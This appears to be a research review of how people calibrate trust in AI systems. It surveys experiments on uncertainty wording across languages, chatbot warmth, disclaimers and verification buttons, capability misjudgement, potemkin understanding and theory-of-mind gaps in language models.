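Uncertainty wording works only if readers interpret it as the designer intended, and their interpretation varies with language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to express how sure they were. When GPT-4o used the most confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin.

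They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw thirty hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, in English and thirty in the other language. Under each question was the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer, based only on the question and this wording.

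When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by how often each model was wrong when it used such wording. For GPT-4o, this gives a 7% chance in English and a 12% chance in Japanese that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones and combines geography questions with exam questions, so it is more useful for comparing languages than for predicting how often users will be misled.

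Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and GPT-4o did the same, using weak wording in most of its Japanese replies. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers. The same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they reveal little about doubt. A developer who tests uncertainty wording only in English can't assume that a translation will have the same effect.

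Rathi and colleagues also found that people tend to rely on a plain statement, such as "The answer is...", even more than on one that expresses certainty. Earlier research found that models rarely mention their confidence unless prompted, so their default style is the one people rely on most.

### Readable translations

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations side by side with the original text, whereas participants in the experiments so far had nothing to compare the answer with. The study compared translations a language model had written to be easy to read with versions the researchers had revised to keep more of the original.

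The revised translations were more faithful for both simple stories and difficult literary and philosophical prose. Participants rated them higher for the stories, but the ratings did not reliably differ for the difficult prose. Showing the source helped people judge the translation only when the source was easy to follow.

Participants gave a single rating for overall quality, so some may have noticed what was missing from the readable version and liked it anyway. The result still matters for organisations that rely on a reviewer to check AI summaries against the original documents, because a reviewer who struggles to follow a contract is likely to have trouble seeing what its summary leaves out.

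### Conversational, warm and polite chatbots

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes false health information more believable. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one of several prepared questions and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

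Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this happens because people usually see machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, and a conversational reply makes this belief less likely to come to mind. ELIZA's therapist rules may have worked similarly.

Because the assistant gave only false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. The style may raise belief in both equally, which would affect people's calibration but not this ability.

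In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also found that warmth increased reliance. People agreed with more of a chatbot's incorrect answers when it had a warm manner, even though they had fact-checking tools. Politeness seems to work differently. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found them less susceptible to a chatbot's hallucinations when it was polite. The findings are compatible, because a chatbot can be polite without being warm or chatty, but they count against the idea that any friendlier manner makes people more credulous.

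### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Sensible people often decline to answer a question when they lack the knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, on how this habit changes when AI advice is available.

Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could skip any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

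In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants also earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

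| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, advice on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
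| Study 4, automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. Study 2 also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

Payment helped somewhat. Participants with money at stake asked for advice less often, and in every experiment, paid participants with AI got more answers right than unpaid participants with AI. They still did worse than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to make people decline when AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

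When a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74, so answering was a reasonable bet given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the advice.

It is less clear whether that belief was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but nobody had told the participants that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such products had some reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments do show that people failed to recognise an unreliable system from its answers. Knowing something about how the system worked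 might have helped, since a model that has learned mostly from text is a doubtful source on the colour of a cartoon turtle.

The effect may also have little to do with fluency. The comparison group received no advice, so a clumsy or hesitant answer might have had the same effect as a smooth one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people trusted the AI, felt that answering had become less risky, or were persuaded by its fluency. Separating these explanations would require giving different groups the same wrong answer in different wording.

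Their results fit earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI's advice was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Verification tools and disclaimers

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a verification tool would reduce belief in the false health claims. Participants saw one of four versions of the assistant:

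- no verification feature
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that they could click to check the information
- a button that they had to click before going on

Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked.

People who choose to check may already be suspicious, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the tool. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending mainly on the user. An optional button may therefore do little for the people who most need it. A compulsory check reaches everyone, but it adds a step to every answer, and people clicking hundreds of times a day may stop reading what appears.

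Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers. This is some evidence against Magnus's view that asking several chatbots would add little. But the finding is only a correlation, and careful people may both consult more sources and make fewer mistakes.

Most chatbots carry a general disclaimer that they can make mistakes. In 2023, researchers in Germany tested a similar notice on 508 adults, who all read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the notice, but excluding these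 people did not change the result.

The information in that chat was correct, so participants who kept trusting it weren't misled. The experiment can't show how a disclaimer affects belief in false answers. Testing that requires both true and false answers. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) used both in an experiment with 419 participants, showing genuine answers, minor hallucinations and major hallucinations, each with and without a warning.

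Even when people read a general disclaimer, it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, because it is the same on every answer. At best, it makes people read more critically. Otherwise, it works like taking 30 points off every rating, which can improve calibration but not discrimination. Wording that varies with the model's confidence in each answer can improve both.

### Planted errors, small stakes and single sessions

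In most of these experiments, a far higher share of answers were wrong than in ordinary use. The experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often a product misleads them. Suppose people accept nine out of ten of a product's wrong answers. If 2% of its answers are wrong, it misleads them on 1.8% of questions. If 20% are wrong, as might happen on an obscure subject, it misleads them on 18%.

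The error rate may also change people's behaviour. People would probably soon stop asking a product that is nearly always wrong, but they have little reason to keep checking one that is nearly always right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. That case is more relevant to anyone deploying current products.

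Participants also had little to lose. A wrong answer about a film cost them ten cents at most, and nobody in Liao and Sundar's experiment had to choose a cancer treatment. Since even ten cents made people somewhat more careful, a serious decision might make them even more careful. But a frightened patient may want to believe good news, and these experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

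Nearly all of the experiments lasted a single session, which can miss slower effects. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Help from an AI immediately raised their accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their performance without AI help had fallen by 15%. An organisation that tests a product for an afternoon could also miss a decline in its staff's own ability to catch the product's mistakes.

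## Experiments on how people judge a system from a few answers

The participants in those experiments judged answers they could see. Anyone deciding where to use an AI product also has to predict answers it hasn't given yet. A shop owner who has seen a chatbot summarise her meeting notes well may let it reply to customers, which is a different task. Several research teams have measured how people make these predictions and where they go wrong.

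### The questions people hand over

A standard test fixes its questions in advance. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out that users choose their own questions, and that their choice depends on what they think the model can do. They write the two situations as two sums:

Score on a fixed test = Σₓ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

Score in use = Σₓ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

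Here x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Question x makes up a share p(x) of the test and a share h(x | f) of the questions people give model f. A better model gets more answers right, but if it impresses people, they may also give it more questions that it can't answer.

In their example, two models get every arithmetic question right. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that people learn first. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

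| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| What users hand over | Arithmetic only | All three kinds |
| Score in use | 100 of 100 (100%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

Users see that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, and use it only for that. They see the stronger one solve multivariable problems and assume it can do all of mathematics. Vafa and colleagues prove that a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give each, whenever it gets right everything the weaker one does and neither is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show how often people use models this way.

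A lower average doesn't always leave the user worse off. The stronger model gives her 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps, these cancel out, and she is worse off only if it harms her more.

### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for how people judge a model's unseen answers from the ones they have seen. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, given that she has seen its answer to x′.

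To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to get a certain question right. They then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 test tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed regular patterns. The researchers trained BERT, a small older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and it reached an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to its predictions, people change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

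Some of these inferences were mistaken. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, keep track of players swapping positions in a football match, people became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

### When mistakes are costly

The researchers also compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched what each model got right and wrong. They varied α, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. A sensible user gives the model a question only if she thinks the chance of a right answer is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

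At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best match, scoring 0.569 out of 1, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, scoring 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, and the gap at 99% is only 0.013. The scores also come from BERT's estimates of what people would believe about 500 pairs of questions, since nobody in the study decided whether to use GPT-4.

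The measure also leaves out how many mistakes each model makes. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how likely people think the model is to correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have put that chance at a little over 60%. The safer conclusion is that people foresaw GPT-4's mistakes no better than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model, even though GPT-4 made fewer.

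### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for such misjudgements. They suggest that people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, and call this "human projection". In their model, an observer perceives the difficulty of a task for an AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

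When λ is 0, the observer sees accurately how hard each task is for the AI, and when λ is 1, she sees only how hard it is for humans. She also assumes the AI has a single level of ability, which she tries to infer from its successes and failures.

With people, this is a reasonable way to learn. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20% (the figures are invented). A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be either sees one answer and applies Bayes' rule:

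| Answer | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Right on a hard question | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75% |
| Right on an easy question | 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) = 55% |
| Wrong on a hard question | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 33% |
| Wrong on an easy question | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) = 9% |

A person judging an AI from a few answers learns the most when it gets a hard question right or an easy one wrong. If the AI's errors don't track what people find difficult, she will give both results too much weight.

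Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty by giving the questions to adults online, who got 67% right on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right and failed about one question in five at every level of human difficulty.

The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the questions that were easiest for people and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated its ability on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones within the same subject. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of other participants, who predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, so they may have only partly assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT.

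Seeing one of ChatGPT's answers also changed people's expectations as the theory predicts. A correct answer raised expectations more if people found the question hard, and a wrong answer lowered them more if people found the question easy.

### Handing over everything

A manager who believes in a single level of ability will struggle to give an AI only part of a job. If the AI beats her staff at one task, she will infer that it is more able overall, and so better at the other tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux show that someone who projects human difficulty completely (λ = 1) never settles on a division of work, even where dividing it would be best.

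They tested this with 117 participants and two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 practice problems with feedback, participants assigned ten problems from each set to a person or to the AI. Giving the easy ones to a person and the hard ones to the AI yields 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

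Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw it presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% chose the best division, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

Most people divided the work sensibly even with Morgan, which they would not have done under complete projection. The black-box presentation also lowered expectations of the AI in general, but allowing for this did not remove the difference in how many people handed over everything. The result was less favourable in an earlier sample of 309 people, where fewer handed everything to the black box but no more chose the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux think these participants hadn't realised which set was easier for people, so they labelled the sets by school level for the later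 sample.

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and shows its answer. People have checked every answer, so Dewey's typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question.

If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably misunderstand the question and give advice on installation. For software that matches texts by its own measure of similarity, the baby-food answer isn't a sign of lower quality than the installation answer.

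The 905 participants, nearly all of them parents or expecting a child, read five real conversations. The first three answers were useful and the last two useless. Half of the participants saw useless answers that other parents had rated as understandable mistakes, and half saw equally useless but stranger ones. Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about six people (1.3%) who had seen strange mistakes and fifteen (3.3%) who had seen understandable ones used Dewey.

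Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so these parents turned away from a good product because its mistakes were odd. Two failures in five conversations made Dewey look worse than it was to both groups. But the groups differed only in how odd the mistakes they saw were, so the oddness must account for the gap between the groups.

Interviewed for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that developers could give more weight in training to the mistakes that damage trust most. That might keep people from abandoning useful products, but it could also make errors look more sensible, and so harder for users to notice, without making them rarer.

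### An experiment that found little effect

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

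More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. The kind of error made little difference. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap that could well be due to chance.

The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux may be smaller than it looks. Participants in their mathematics experiment saw one answer before revising their expectations, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten results and then a summary with the error rate. Someone who knows the error rate has less need to guess the system's ability from one striking mistake.

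The bids may also have failed to show a real effect. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also averaged bids over easy and hard diagrams. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams might have bid less for those and more for the hard ones, leaving the average unchanged. In a survey, expectations of AI fell more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. Participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, though this analysis was exploratory.

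People reacted weakly even to the number of errors. A 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents on average with a tool that succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents with one that succeeds 50% of the time. Bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so those who had seen only one error may have bid low because they doubted their instructions.

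Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's, as long as they can tell what these are. People readily rely on a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else. A chatbot's limits are harder to learn because users can ask it anything and it answers in ordinary language.

### What an interface suggests

People often form expectations of a product from the features on its screen, before they have tested it. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also listed topics and checked facts. Half of each group saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

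People who saw three functions correctly rated the assistant as more versatile. Their ratings of its intelligence rose only slightly, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also found no reliable effect on trust in the assistant's ability, its honesty, or its concern for the user's interests. The explanation didn't make the assistant seem more intelligent either, although in earlier research longer explanations had raised readers' confidence in individual answers.

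Participants who thought the assistant was versatile tended to think it was intelligent, and those who thought it was intelligent tended to trust it. A designer who saw these correlations in a survey without random assignment might have expected that adding functions would raise trust.

The participants saw one fixed page and couldn't give the assistant a task of their own. A sample of 270 can also miss small effects. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people will credit a product with general ability just because it lists many features. Watching the product succeed at something difficult may persuade them more.

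### Whether human difficulty predicts AI errors

Using human difficulty to predict where an AI system will fail is a mistake only to the extent that the system has trouble with different things than people do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, and the researchers rated each item's difficulty by how likely people thought the average person was to fail it.

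Models generally did worse on the items that people expected to be hard, so people's expectations were a useful guide, unlike in the mathematics experiment with ChatGPT. The range of tasks may explain the difference, since Zhou and colleagues used sums of single digits up to sums of 100-digit numbers, while school mathematics covers a much narrower range.

Models that succeeded on hard items could still fail on easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and the researchers found that, with few exceptions, models made mistakes even at the easiest levels. Older models often responded without giving an answer, whereas newer ones tended to give a plausible wrong one. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy items. Only simple additions and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe, because anyone can verify them quickly.

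These models are now outdated, and the study left out systems that use tools or advanced reasoning. In a newer study, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 recent models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of tasks, each with four versions of the same problem.

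The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The average for the same five models was 85.8%. Across all 18 models, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks.

If a model got 97% of its answers right and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain kinds of tasks. This helps a user who finds out which tasks those are, but someone who tries a few others will see a run of correct answers and no sign of the weakness.

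The exam makes easy tasks look harder for models than they usually are, because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of several slightly older models had failed. People got 90.8% right on the original versions of the problems, less than the best models did on single attempts. The researchers didn't ask people to repeat the problems, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

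Such gaps may arise partly from how networks learn. A person who can do calculus has normally mastered arithmetic, because she learned it first. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) tested whether small networks also master the simpler skill, by training them on a task that depends on several simple sums. The networks became very accurate on ordinary cases but learned only a patchy version of the sums, which explained some of their failures on specially constructed cases. It is unknown whether this also happens in large commercial models.

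The gaps are much larger on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results from July on 85 problems that require looking over an image repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models may do better. The six models tended to succeed on different problems, so a user who has learned where one product fails can't assume another will fail in the same places.

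## Tests of models that separate good answers from competence

Researchers test whether a model has the capacity its answers suggest by changing the question or task in a way that shouldn't trouble anyone with that capacity, then checking whether the model still succeeds.

### Right answers from irrelevant cues

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses well. Some of the horse photographs in its training data carried a small tag naming their source, and the classifier had come to rely on the tag, a problem researchers call "shortcut learning". The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of one. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not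 have exposed the problem, because some of those had the tag too.

Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a similar weakness in a language test that asks what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, such as "removed" or "repaired". If a tree has fallen on a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" must be the roof. The designers wanted the test to require common sense, but a model can get this question right from word statistics, since people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

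### Potemkin understanding

Teachers routinely infer from a few good answers that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains what this inference depends on and why it may fail for models.

Take the concept of a haiku, and let X be the set of all texts relevant to it, including possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function

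f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every text it counts as valid and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven has a different f, so she accepts some poems that aren't haikus and rejects some that are.

Nobody can check a student's interpretation on every text in X. A few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

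if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one keystone question wrong. For example, the student who thinks there should be eight syllables will reveal the mistake as soon as they are asked for a definition.

The interpretations possible for a language model form another set, Fₗ. If this set includes misunderstandings that no person has, a model can pass the keystone even though f ≠ f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages. Keystones are valid tests for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, or more generally if models have no misunderstandings that people lack. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then produced words that didn't fit it. When asked, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

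Under this framework, exam scores are still useful for predicting results on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample, but any other conclusions people draw from the score are in doubt.

### What the potemkin experiment found

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of that concept, generate new ones and edit existing ones.

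| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, except that the researchers doubled it for classification. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, which doubling turns into a rate of 1. The classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are already shares of wrong answers, but an online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves them too.

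Some of the classification errors may be matters of opinion. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the psychological ones. The numbers in a game determine whether a strategy is dominant, but deciding whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism" takes judgement, and the researchers settled it by a majority vote of three psychologists.

The generation errors in game theory are harder to dispute because a program checked the answers. Gemini 2.0 failed all nine of these tasks. But many of the tasks had extra conditions, such as that every number in the payoff table be different, and a model could understand the concept and still break a condition. Read literally, this condition is impossible for symmetric games, where the two players' payoffs have to match, but that affects at most 7 of the 224 generated examples.

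Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with 2% or less for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the edits wrong, so inconsistent understanding can't explain all its errors. It may have consistently misunderstood some of the concepts, or understood them but made mistakes in the editing.

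The weakest part of the paper's argument is its claim that humans would not make such mistakes. The claim rests on selected examples, and no group of people did the tasks for comparison. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, as noted in the online critique. If so, reciting a definition is a poor test of understanding in people too, and the models' failures seem less specific to machines.

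Even without the comparison with people, the error rates show that a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept. Requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition only modestly improved predictions of whether they could. A model that can produce definitions may also misjudge them. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could spot terms used in the wrong context but sometimes rejected correct definitions.

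### Recognising a belief and predicting an action

A similar gap appears in tests of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe and how they will act on it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one of them, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions:

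1. Does Mary know about the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. If she pays, is that reasonable?

GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Guessing would score 50%, so the 40.0% suggests a systematic error, such as judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. People were more consistent across the three questions. The researchers also reworded the third question in several ways for three older models, which never scored above 30%, so the wording doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

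In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) examined how general this gap is and how much of it goes away with help. They tested three fairly small models with public weights on four benchmarks, including SimpleToM. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%.

The gaps were smaller on two other benchmarks, and sometimes reversed. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the models' scores for recognising attitudes ranged from 8.5 points above to 0.8 points below their scores for applying beliefs. On DynToM, where mental states change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. These small gaps aren't a sign of competence, because the models did poorly on both kinds of question, with overall accuracy of 36%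 to 43% on OpenToM and 13% to 36% on DynToM. The gaps are also harder to interpret because, unlike SimpleToM, neither benchmark has matched questions about each story.

A simple reminder closed about half of Llama's gap on SimpleToM. When the prompt included the question about the character's knowledge and Llama's own answer, correct predictions of behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Brief extra training on a related solved question raised this to 69.7%, but the combined score for behaviour and reasonableness was still only 51.7%. Solved examples in the prompt raised behaviour prediction to 66.0% but lowered the score for reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%.

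The improvement shows that Llama's normal score understates what it can do, a possibility that Millière and Rathkopf accuse researchers of neglecting. It doesn't show that the model could have managed alone, because the reminder also points out which fact matters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues found that a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped much less than a reminder. A company could build reminders into its product, but only for situations where it knows beforehand what the model is likely to overlook.

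Llama's scores also depended on how the researchers ran the test. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues had reported 88.1% for knowledge, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for reasonableness on the same benchmark, while the later study reported 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. Both studies found a large gap between knowledge and behaviour, but neither alone firmly establishes its size.

The gap between explaining and applying also affects decisions. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems from an economic theory of where competing sellers should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried it out in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, though only 25.9% of the time.

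### The same question in another form

In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 specialist exam questions correctly, in both Spanish and English. Scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart, and they don't show how well the models would do if the questions looked different, so researchers look beyond ordinary scores.

One way to test whether a model's good answers reflect competence is to ask the same questions in a different format. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve current models questions from medical benchmarks with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Every model did worse, and two models specialised in medicine lost the most, about 40 percentage points each.

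Part of this drop comes from losing lucky guesses. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63% (50.9 + 49.1 × 0.25). The options must have helped in other ways, for example by letting the models rule out poor answers. Doctors also do this in exams, so a fair comparison would measure how much their scores fall without the options. For a clinic, though, the lower figure is probably more relevant, because diagnoses there aren't chosen from a list of four.

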